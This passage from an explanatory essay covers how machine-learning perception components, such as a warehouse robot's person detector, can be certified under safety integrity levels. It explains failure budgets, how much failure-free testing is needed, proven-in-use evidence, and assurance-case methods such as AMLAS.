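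Their comparison with line fitting also shows what can go wrong. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets whose usual summary statistics agree to two decimal places. One set scatters around a straight line and another follows a curve. A third contains one outlier, and in the fourth a single remote point determines the slope. Nobody could distinguish the four sets using only those statistics. Braband and Schäbe conclude that an assessor must check whether the type of model suits the problem, whether the training data represent real use, how the developers detect outliers and how they measure the fit.

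The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes nearly the same assessment, in which the assessor analyses the model and then treats it as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. It leaves out the step of taking a share of the failure budget. It also notes that statistics give only a confidence limit on the error rate for a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound.

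In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) defend numerical targets without calling the errors random. A network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so its faults are systematic. Some faults will still remain, and some inputs will trigger them. Testers have good techniques for estimating how often this happens in learned components.

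### A two-class example

Braband and Schäbe work through a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. To put it in the warehouse, suppose the robot had a simple sensor whose reading tended to be low with a person in the aisle and high in an empty one. The readings in each group follow a normal distribution. The robot stops if the reading is at or below a threshold z, so the dangerous error is a reading above z when someone is there. Its probability is

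α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings with a person present, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail on up to one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe split this budget equally, allowing 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. If the developers knew m and σ exactly, they could set α to the full 0.05. But they have to estimate both from a sample, so they use a pessimistic confidence limit for each and allow a probability γ that the limit is wrong. The algorithm's 0.05 then has to cover α + 2γ, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

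This caution raises the threshold more when there is less data. With m and σ known exactly, α = 0.025 puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The pessimistic limits raise it to about 2.56 measured standard deviations with 100 sample readings and 2.13 with 1,000. A higher threshold makes the robot stop needlessly in more empty aisles. If readings from empty aisles had the same spread and averaged four standard deviations higher, the robot would stop in 2% of them with the threshold at 1.96 and in about 7% at 2.56.

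At SIL 4 the whole budget is 0.0001. The same split leaves α = 0.000025, and the threshold rises to just over four standard deviations even if m and σ are known exactly. The robot would stop for about half of all empty aisles. The calculation would also depend on the far tail of the distribution, from which a developer with 1,000 readings probably has no examples.

Braband and Schäbe assume a normal distribution and warn that a real project would have to justify it. Nobody has a comparable formula for camera images, which have many thousands of pixel values. They call their example academic and end with the challenge of finding, from only a set of classified points on a plane, the assumptions under which a safety argument for a given SIL holds, and a way to check those assumptions in practice. For now, they recommend using AI where no SIL is necessary, or having a simpler conventional system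 check its dangerous decisions. They show where the network's error rate belongs in the safety calculation, but the developer still has to find that rate.

### The robot's share of the budget

SIL 2 limits the robot's whole stop function to fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which at ten encounters an hour is fewer than one failure in ten million encounters. The camera, computer and brake circuit already account for 8 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, leaving 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the detector, or one miss in 50 million encounters. Better hardware would allow the detector a higher miss rate, but never above one in ten million.

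Suppose the detector misses one person in a thousand. At ten encounters an hour, it would fail dangerously 10⁻² times an hour, or about once every four days of continuous running. This rate is 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit and 1,000 times the SIL 1 limit. The developers cannot claim a lower rate by arguing that pedestrians often step aside, because the analysts already took that into account when they chose SIL 2.

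The same detector would rate much better in a function that acts once a year. The limits for such a function apply per demand, and a miss rate of 10⁻³ is at the strict end of the SIL 2 band, before adding hardware failures, which count toward the same limit.

### Error rates of classifiers

Adler and Klaes object that learned components can hardly meet such targets. They put the error rate of data-driven models on common classification tasks between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures, while SIL 4 requires 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand. On its face, the comparison rules out SIL 3 and SIL 4 but not the lower levels, since the models' error rates span the bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The figures also date from 2022, and a tenfold improvement on the best of them would reach the SIL 3 band.

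The objection is much stronger for functions that work continuously. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay below one error per thousand hours. That error limit is the laxest of the aviation limits Lohn lists, and the car industry's laxest limit is a thousand times lower. Image classifiers in 2020 made more than one error per hundred images. They have improved since, but a very large gap remains.

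Lohn's calculation counts every wrong image as a failure, which overstates the problem. The classifiers sorted photographs into many categories, and confusing two breeds of dog would be harmless in a warehouse. Kläs and colleagues separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, using the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. The component violates safety only if it confidently reports that there is no sign when there is one. Reporting a sign that isn't there does not count against the target, nor does missing a sign if the component warns that it is unsure. They set a limit of 0.002 for the dangerous error and require 99.99% confidence that the rate is below it. A test on 100,000 images of stop signs passes if the model misses fewer than 149. The limit falls within the SIL 2 band for functions that act on demand, and a developer could run such a test. Adler and Kläs both belong to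 this group, so they object to rates taken from a SIL table, not to numerical targets as such.

An encounter also produces many images. If the robot's camera takes ten a second and the robot has two seconds to notice someone, the detector gets twenty chances. Its errors aren't independent, because their causes persist from one image to the next. A detector that doesn't recognize a worker crouching in a grey coat will probably fail in all twenty images. If one person in a thousand looks like that, the miss rate per encounter is about 10⁻³ however many images the camera takes. Treating the errors as independent, with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, would give 10⁻²⁰. Developers therefore can't derive the miss rate per encounter from a published error rate per image and have to measure it.

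The choice of target also matters a great deal, as recent work on driverless trains shows. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that one analysis gave automated driving functions objectives from SIL 1 up to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, while the research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, for obstacle detection on slow freight trains. If an obstacle appeared once every thousand hours, a 1% probability of failure would mean 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, a hundred times that limit.

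These are objectives, not measured rates. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from the available performance data that a single learned detector cannot reach SIL 3, so they combine several channels. A 1% limit is more realistic, since the best error rates Adler and Klaes quoted in 2022 were already below it. Human performance might also justify a lax target. Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which train drivers, even in good visibility, could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles. A detector that failed on 1% of demands would be a large improvement.

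### How many failure-free trials a test needs

Suppose the detector misses each person with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below p, a tester needs enough encounters that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

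For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p failure-free encounters. This is the counterpart of the 3/λ failure-free hours that Ladkin calculated for conventional software. With the laxest value in each band, the formulas give these requirements:

| Level | Failure-free demands (function acts at most once a year) | Failure-free hours (function acts more often) | Failure-free encounters for the robot |
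|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Testing is practical for a function that rarely acts. A team could stage 299 realistic trials in a few weeks, and even the 29,956 needed for SIL 4 might be feasible with recorded scenes, provided the trials were independent.

The robot needs 30 million encounters, which would again take a single machine 342 years. A fleet of a hundred would take about three and a half years, and a fleet of a thousand about four months. If the hardware leaves the detector only a fifth of the budget, each of these would take five times as long.

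The test is also difficult for good detectors to pass. A detector that misses people half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million encounters without a miss, and one that is ten times better than the limit has a 74% chance. The test can continue after a single miss, but the required number of encounters rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 47 million. Developers who expect to pass need either a detector far better than the target or time for a much longer test.

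Gleirscher and colleagues consider plain random sampling unsuitable because it needs too many images to estimate a small error probability. Instead, they analyse the network mathematically and divide the images it recognizes as obstacles into classes. Within a class, any image can be changed gradually into any other, and the network recognizes every image along the way as an obstacle. Testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, and with 100 equally common classes it takes 519 draws on average. Images that fit no class show obstacles the network does not recognize, and if there are many of them, the developers retrain the network.

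The method finds gaps with far fewer images, but it can only find gaps that the database can reveal. If nobody has photographed a fallen catenary mast, drawing more images will not produce one. The draws must also reflect how often each kind of obstacle occurs on real tracks before anyone can turn the result into a failure rate.

### Hours of use as evidence

A developer can also collect evidence from products already in service. IEC 61508 allows this under the name "proven in use". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists both this and a measured rate of dangerous failures as routes for learned components.

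Braband and Schäbe give the necessary experience as 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, and remark that that much experience is hard to accumulate. Their SIL 4 figure agrees with the table above, but their SIL 1 figure is ten times too high. Their earlier paper, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is 3 divided by the limit of 10⁻⁵. Three million hours would fit the strict end of the SIL 1 band, but on that basis SIL 4 would need 3 × 10⁹ hours, so the later SIL 1 figure is probably a mistake.

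Existing standards accept less evidence than the statistics require. Schäbe and Braband quote the railway standard EN 50129, which recommends a million hours of operation, with at least two years' experience, for high confidence at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A million hours without failure supports a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour at 95% confidence, which is only SIL 1. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found that IEC 61508's guidance on statistical evaluation, in Annex D of Part 7, gives "sparse and sometimes misleading information", and set out to replace it. The standard's third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples, according to the online standards catalogue Genorma.

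Schäbe and Braband explain that counting hours of use can work even for deterministic software, because the outside world triggers the software's fixed faults at unpredictable moments. If there are many possible failures, each rare and independent of the others, a theorem shows that together they behave like a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant average rate. The formula 3/λ assumes such a process. It holds only if the environment stays the same and represents the intended use, and if the operators record all hours of use and notice and record every failure.

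Schäbe and Braband illustrate the risk with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. By their rough estimate, the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a known accident on the day before the first one. Those hours would have supported a claim that the failure rate was at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is not low enough for SIL 1. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The machine therefore became more dangerous as operators gained experience, so a constant failure rate would have been the wrong model even with more hours.

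No realistic amount of testing can show that a system meets the strictest targets. Littlewood and Strigini reached this conclusion in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli independently. According to Ladkin's 2016 talk, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a manufacturer would need data from a whole fleet's operating lifetime to satisfy the certification rules for airliner flight controls. At 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, the limit for the most critical aircraft software in Lohn's list, the formula requires three billion failure-free hours.

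The 1993 results do not rule out statistical testing for more modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini later wrote guidance on it for the European Space Agency, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997). The robot's SIL 2 limit is a thousand times less strict than the aircraft limit, and a large fleet could accumulate the necessary hours of operation.

A fleet operator still has to know when the detector fails. If the robot misses someone who then steps aside, nobody may notice, and the log will show a successful hour. So Ladkin asks for detailed logs that show no failures, including masked ones. One solution is to let a conventional laser scanner control the stop while the detector runs alongside it but cannot affect the robot. The scanner's record reveals the detector's misses without exposing anyone to the untested network, but the developers would learn little about people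 whom the scanner also misses.

### Prior evidence and operational profiles

Developers usually know something about their product before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them count that knowledge as evidence. A cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of what they believe. Suppose the robot's developers have good reason to be 90% confident that the detector misses no more than one person in 100 million. They know nothing about the remaining 10%, so they assume the worst case, a true rate just above the SIL 2 limit of one in 10 million. They then need 8.3 million failure-free encounters for 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit, compared with 30 million without prior evidence. If they start with only 50% confidence, they need about 33 million, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed.

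The saving therefore depends on strong evidence from before the test. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, doubt that developers of learned components can easily obtain it, because networks are sensitive to small input changes and have an enormous number of possible inputs. The obvious source is a good development process, but nobody has shown how much a given process lowers a network's failure rate.

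Dong and colleagues propose a reliability model that uses information about individual inputs. It starts from the operational profile, the frequencies with which the system meets different inputs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each: the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, and the probability λᵢ that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall probability of a misclassification is

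λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Suppose there are only two cells. The robot has 90% of its encounters in bright light, where it misses one person in 10,000, and 10% in dim light, where it misses one in 100. Its overall miss rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the warehouse adds a night shift and half the encounters take place in dim light, the rate rises to about 5 × 10⁻³, even though the network hasn't changed.

They tried the model on a task from Siemens Mobility that closely resembles Braband and Schäbe's challenge, with two classes of points in a square. The closest points of different classes lay 0.004013 apart, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 cells. They estimated the profile from the density of the data and tested the network on random points inside each cell. They estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%, with an almost identical upper confidence bound. A plain average over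 all cells was lower, at 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the data were also densest.

The network got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, which is more than three times the model's upper bound. If the data follow the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, this error rate estimates the same probability as the model does. One possible cause of the gap is how they treat cells that contain no data. They decide the correct answer for such a cell by a vote among the network's own predictions, so where the network is consistently wrong, the vote gives the same wrong answer. They acknowledge that trusting the vote is a strong assumption if such regions exist, and suggest asking people to label more points.

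For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a few features and test only a sample of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognizes traffic signs. They say that learning the operational profile from sparse data is still an unsolved problem, although they expect it to be easier for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of road data. Their model helps identify which conditions contribute most to the errors, but it cannot yet support a claim of one miss in ten million.

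### Why a large test can still mislead

All the calculations above assume that each trial is independent and resembles future use. Images from the same encounter are not independent. A developer might report 30 million correctly classified images, but at twenty images per encounter these come from only 1.5 million encounters. That supports an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too high for SIL 1. Separate encounters may also be related. If the same fifty employees cross the aisle every day in the same yellow vests, the test provides little evidence of how the model will handle a visitor in a dark coat.

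Conditions in use may also drift away from those in the test, as TR 5469 warns. Kläs and colleagues allow for this in the stop-sign calculation by assuming that one image in 2,000 comes from outside the conditions the developers planned for, perhaps because the car has crossed a border or the signs have a new design. Since nobody has tested the model in those conditions, they count all such images as failures. This lowers the limit for the test from 0.002 to about 0.0015 and the permitted number of misses from 148 to roughly 105. The correction is manageable for the car because its target is lax. For the robot, one unplanned encounter in 2,000 would by itself be 5,000 times the failure rate that SIL 2 allows. The developers would have to show that fewer than one encounter in ten million falls outside the planned conditions, and no expert could estimate that with any confidence.

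Counting every unplanned input as a failure is pessimistic. Lohn tested five standard image classifiers on a thousand photographs degraded in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkness and covered areas, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Many small covered patches did more damage than one large patch of the same total area, which matters if workers often stand behind wire mesh. Lohn also cites similar results for speech recognition. A system with word error rates of 3% to 5% on clearly read text had an error rate of about 23% on Indian-accented speech, compared with 22% for human listeners.

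Lohn suggests another kind of integrity level for such conditions. Certifiers would define degrees of distance from the training data, estimate how often each occurs and set a required performance for each. This would be more realistic than assuming total failure, but even a gradual decline can exceed the SIL 2 limit. Suppose a detector missed one person in ten million under normal lighting and one in a thousand under poor lighting. That decline would be gradual by most standards, but the detector would still exceed its limit if one encounter in a thousand took place in poor light.

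Purely statistical measures may also overlook rare situations in which the function performs consistently poorly, as Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a wheelchair user, and the detector misses every one. These misses alone produce 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, ten times the SIL 1 limit. A test with 30,000 encounters has a 74% chance of including no wheelchair users. The full 30 million would include about 300 and expose the fault. But if wheelchair users accounted for only one encounter in 20 million, the detector could miss every one of them and still meet its SIL 2 target, because the target limits only the risk averaged over everyone in the aisle.

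TR 5469 recommends including rare but serious events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. The tests would then include many more wheelchairs than the robot meets in use, so testers would have to convert the results back to real frequencies to get a failure rate they could compare with a SIL.

After finding that fault, the developers would naturally retrain the network on images of wheelchairs. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component with a corrected fault usually counts as a different component, because the earlier hours of operation were logged with the old version. The fleet of a hundred robots would then need another three and a half years of running without failure. The developers could save time by replaying recorded encounters to the new network, but recordings used to train it, or to find and fix its faults, would not count as independent evidence.

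## The case for arguing that the chosen measures are sufficient

A developer who follows a table of measures still needs a reason to think that the table suits a neural network, and one whose detector passes a long test needs a reason to think that the test conditions resembled those in the warehouse. Supporters of assurance cases want developers to write these reasons down, and want approval to depend on whether the reasons are sound. British regulators had already taken this approach with oil platforms, air traffic control and military equipment.

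### Goal-setting regulation in Britain

On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen proposed a new way of regulating offshore safety, and the government accepted all its recommendations (Hansard, 1996). According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), operators had to submit a safety case for each installation from 31 May 1993. The safety case had to show that they managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

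Managers at the 21 companies surveyed generally supported the idea, though many complained about paperwork and some feared a drift back to detailed rules. The Health and Safety Executive also reported a substantial reduction in risk, but this finding came from risk estimates in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, which are weaker evidence than accident counts.

Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use a cliff edge to explain the reasoning. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high, whereas a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over and to show that the chosen method works. Under the prescriptive rule, an owner who installs the rail has met the legal duty even if people climb over it, so the blame for an accident falls on whoever wrote the rule. Prescriptive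 rules are also based on past experience, which may be a poor guide to new technology, and they can prevent companies from adopting better practice later.

Penny and Eaton worked at the Civil Aviation Authority, which was drafting a goal-based rule, SW01, for air traffic software. Under the draft, a supplier needs arguments and evidence for four claims:

- The safety requirements are right for the system.
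- The software meets them.
- Developers can trace each requirement into the finished software, and the software's other functions do no harm.
- All the evidence comes from a known version of the software.

Evidence about the software itself, such as a test result, also needs evidence that the result is trustworthy. For the more critical requirements, the regulator expects a second, independent argument, partly because testing alone is convincing only up to about 100,000 hours between failures. The robot's SIL 2 limit requires a million hours between failures.

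British defence rules moved in the same direction. The 1996 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 defined its own safety integrity levels, which differed from those in other standards and caused confusion, according to *SIL ratings to be scrapped?* (Inge, 2013), a mailing-list message from a Ministry of Defence official. Issue 3, dated 17 December 2004, dropped the levels from its mandatory part. It instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments (Hamilton, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*). Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2007), requires an argument that the evidence is "sufficient to show that the system is safe". The argument must also suit the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. A neural network in a safety function would need a demanding argument on all three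 counts.

### Why Adler and Klaes reject tables for machine learning

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, applied this approach to industrial machinery. In their proposal from the project, Adler and Klaes consider the alternative of writing new tables of measures for AI. At each SIL, the new measures should be as effective as the existing ones for programmed software. But the standards do not specify how effective those are, and engineers do not apply the SIL failure limits to software.

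Suppose a committee proposes that a SIL 2 detector needs 100,000 training images and tests in three kinds of lighting. To check this, it would have to know how many dangerous failures remain in ordinary software after a team has applied the SIL 2 techniques. No standard gives that number, so the committee has no benchmark for its proposal. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, find a similar gap in conventional software between evidence that a team followed a process and the integrity that the software needs. They propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product.

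A defender of tables can reply that engineers have used the software tables for many years without such a number. Their experience with conventional software may partly make up for the missing number, but a new table for neural networks would start without that experience.

Adler and Klaes also object that tables leave assumptions about the surroundings unstated. This matters little for a light barrier that stops a press, because its task is simple. A mobile robot that steers around people has to estimate where each person is going, how fast, and what a stack of pallets might be hiding. Each estimate relies on assumptions about the place and the people in it. A standard can require techniques for finding these assumptions, and an auditor can check that the developer used those techniques, but the standard does not explain why they would find every assumption that matters.

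This has already caused problems in the car industry. ISO 26262 did not adequately cover functions that depend on awareness of surrounding traffic. Such a function can work as designed and still be unsafe because its sensors or its ability to interpret the situation are too limited. The industry therefore developed a second standard, ISO/PAS 21448. Its scope included driver assistance at low levels of automation, with a warning that higher levels might need further measures. Adler and Klaes conclude that the implicit argument would again have gaps, which are hard to find until someone writes the argument out.

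Writing out the safety argument does not guarantee a complete list of assumptions either, but it does give a reviewer something specific to dispute. The objection is also weaker for a closed warehouse than for an open yard with cyclists, where engineers may not foresee everything that moves. A committee could probably list the main assumptions for a common type of warehouse robot, and a table could include them.

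### The generic argument step by step

Adler and Klaes propose a generic argument, instead of tables, that developers adapt to their system. It begins with the claim that the system avoids learned models as far as reasonably practicable. For the robot, the developers would have to explain why a laser scanner and ordinary software could not do the job. If the scanner and software were enough, the robot would use them and the argument would stop there.

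The developers next show that they have limited the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable. They might add a plausibility check that halts the robot if the camera image goes black, or a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. This step comes before any claim about the network's quality, so developers cannot use a good test result to justify leaving out a cheap bumper.

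Only then do they claim that each remaining learned model is sufficiently safe. Adler and Klaes divide this into two claims: that the developers have made dangerous failures as improbable as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability is below a target. Different phases of the work support each claim:

| Phase | Work on the robot's detector | Failures as improbable as reasonably practicable | Failures below the target |
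|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the task, the warehouse conditions and what counts as a person | Supports | Supports |
| Construction | Choose and train a network | Supports | – |
| Analysis | Study its errors and decide what to improve | Supports | – |
| Testing | Measure the miss rate on new data | – | Supports |
| Operation | Watch for changes and collect new cases | Supports | Supports |

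Training can lower the miss rate but does not reliably measure it; the final test is for measuring it. The two phases use different data, so the developers have to argue separately that each data set is good enough for its purpose.

Neither claim is enough alone. Suppose the best detector that anyone can reasonably build misses one person in 10,000. Its developers have done everything reasonably practicable, yet at ten encounters an hour it would miss someone about every six weeks. Suppose another detector meets its target, but a few thousand euros' worth of images from the night shift would halve its misses. Its developers could stop if the target were the only criterion, but they could not claim to have done everything reasonably practicable. That claim also becomes harder to justify as methods improve, whereas a table stays the same until a committee revises it.

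The target does not have to come from a SIL. The developers could argue that the robot should hit people no more often than the forklift drivers it replaces, but they would have to defend that comparison and find out how often the drivers hit people. The first claim is also hard to prove. Developers can record which measures they tried and how much each one helped, but a critic can always name another measure. Adler and Klaes present only the general structure, without the detailed reasoning or specific measures, so a developer has to supply much of the argument.

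### Building the argument during development

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, fills in more of those details. It has six stages that developers work through while they build the component. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template that developers complete with their own claims and evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

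The developers start with the car and its surroundings, and work out from these what the detector must do. They might take the number of stop signs that a careful human driver misses per thousand miles, estimate how many signs the car will pass, and allow for the camera photographing each sign many times. In the example, this leads to three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

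In the second stage, they translate these requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates the signs. They require a score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when the sign is partly covered.

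A detector can pass under this translation without meeting the original requirement. Suppose it finds the sign in only 90% of images, rather than the required 95%, but locates it perfectly each time and never raises a false alarm. Its score would be 0.90, which passes. The 95% is also ambiguous. If it is an average over all images, a detector could meet it by finding nineteen signs every time and never finding the twentieth. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and the pattern contains a separate claim that the translation is valid. A reviewer who challenged that claim could find both problems before anyone trained a network.

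The third stage covers data. The developers argue that their images are relevant to the place of use, complete enough to cover its conditions, accurately labelled and suitably balanced across types of sign. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove images of signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. A critic could ask whether synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

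In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate networks, record the reason for each design decision, and test the candidates on data kept back from training. If several meet the requirements, the developers choose the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms.

The fifth stage is verification, using data that the development team has not seen. Testers include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They can also increase simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. Because difficult cases are more common in these tests than in use, the test error rate is not the failure rate on the road.

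In the last stage, the developers install the network in the car. In the example, the car's computer requires a compressed version that stores the network's learned values less precisely, which can make it perform worse. The developers therefore repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also plan to monitor the network in use and to review whether the original safety requirements still make sense. This review matters because deployment can reveal hazards that the design stages did not identify, as happened with an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer described by Paterson and colleagues. For example, the tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The new hazards led the team to reassess the hazard analysis from the first stage.

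Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that people can build a safety argument with the method, but not that the resulting systems are safer than they would have been if their developers had chosen measures from a table. Paterson and colleagues also list problems they have not solved, including how to define precise safety measures for a network and how to justify the requirements on its data.

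Adler and Klaes, writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardization, point out that AMLAS does not define what is sufficiently safe. The threshold must come from the analysis in the first stage, and if that analysis sets it too low, the developers can complete every later stage and still produce an unsafe detector. ExamAI's two claims address this weakness by requiring the developers to defend the threshold and to keep improving the detector as long as that is reasonably practicable.

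### Testing claims after release

An argument written before release depends on predictions about use. Adler and Klaes would check these predictions by attaching safety performance indicators to the argument's claims and assumptions. Each indicator is a measurement taken while the system is in service that shows whether a particular claim or assumption is true. The idea also appears in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

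One assumption about the robot is that people cross its path ten times an hour. This is easy to monitor because the robot can count crossings. Suppose the count rises to thirty because the warehouse has hired more staff. A detector that misses one person in 50 million would then fail 6 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour instead of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which was exactly its share of the SIL 2 budget. Together with the hardware's 8 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, this would put the stop function over its limit of 10⁻⁶, although the detector and the hardware are as good as before.

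An indicator for the miss rate itself would take years to confirm a claimed rate of one in 50 million, but it could cast doubt on the claim almost at once. A hundred robots running continuously have 720,000 encounters in a month. At the claimed rate, the chance of even one miss in that month would be about 1.4%, so a single confirmed miss would be a good reason to doubt the claim and investigate.

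Indicators can also reveal situations that nobody foresaw. If robots in an open yard keep braking late for one kind of object, the engineers may discover that their analysis left out cargo bicycles. But an indicator that counts misses helps only if another sensor, an accident report or a person watching the recordings reveals the misses.

Someone must also act on the results. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard already required contractors to analyse operational data that might refute the safety case, and to take remedial action if it did. Without such a rule, a company could collect indicators for years and keep operating a system whose safety argument no longer held.

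### A short argument for the robot's detector

A simplified argument for the warehouse robot shows how these elements fit together. Suppose the developers fit a bumper that cuts the motor on contact and lower the robot's speed. Tests show that these measures prevent injury in nine out of ten collisions. The analysts therefore repeat the risk assessment and allow the stop function to fail ten times as often as before, up to the SIL 1 limit of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. After subtracting the hardware's share of those failures, they can allow the detector to miss about one person in 1.1 million.

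The top-level claim is that the stop function is acceptably safe for this robot in this warehouse. Five claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs a learned detector | In a trial, a robot with only a laser scanner also stopped for pallets and was too slow for normal work | No available scanner can tell people from pallets |
| A missed person is seldom injured | Collision tests with the bumper at the reduced speed | The robot does not trap people against a shelf |
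| The developers have reduced misses as far as reasonably practicable | A record of each measure tried, its cost and its effect | The developers know of the methods that comparable teams use |
| The detector misses fewer than one person in 1.1 million | No misses in 3.3 million recorded encounters | The encounters are independent and resemble future use, and the developers would have noticed a miss |
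| The developers will notice if conditions change | Indicators for crossings, lighting and missed people | Someone reads the alerts and can stop the robots |

A hundred robots running continuously could record the 3.3 million encounters in about four and a half months, while their scanners controlled the stop. If they recorded no misses, the developers could be 95% confident that the detector met its limit.

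In a weak version of this argument, the robots recorded the images, but the developers ran the detector on them later, using a powerful computer in the office. The robots' own computers are smaller and need a compressed version of the network, so the argument contains no test result for the network installed in them. The compressed version may handle most images identically and still miss a faint figure in a dark coat. The fourth claim therefore fails, and so does the top-level claim.

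Menon, Hawkins and colleagues call such missing information an assurance deficit in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, guidance for British defence projects. Developers may leave a deficit in place if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Removing this one would cost little. The recordings contain 66 million images, at twenty per encounter, and a hundred robot computers, each processing ten images a second, could work through them in about eighteen hours. If the compressed network missed one person, the developers would need about 5.1 million encounters in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim.

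Menon and colleagues also expect developers to look for evidence against their claims and assess how it affects the argument. The developers might stage encounters they expect the detector to fail, such as a person kneeling behind wire mesh. They might also question the assumption about trapping, because the aisles are narrow and have shelves on both sides. If people could often be trapped, the bumper would prevent fewer than nine in ten injuries, and the developers would have to return to the stricter SIL 2 limit.

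### What settles whether the measures are enough

The robot's argument uses a SIL limit, a numerical test and a hardware failure rate. Supporters of assurance cases do not object to any of these as evidence. Penny and colleagues think compliance with a standard such as IEC 61508 helps support several of SW01's claims, but they expect developers to add evidence about how the product behaves. Inge explains that British defence suppliers can also propose a standard that uses SILs, and the guidance in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has an annex on adopting IEC 61508. The robot's developers could follow that standard for the brake circuit and reserve the longer argument for the network.

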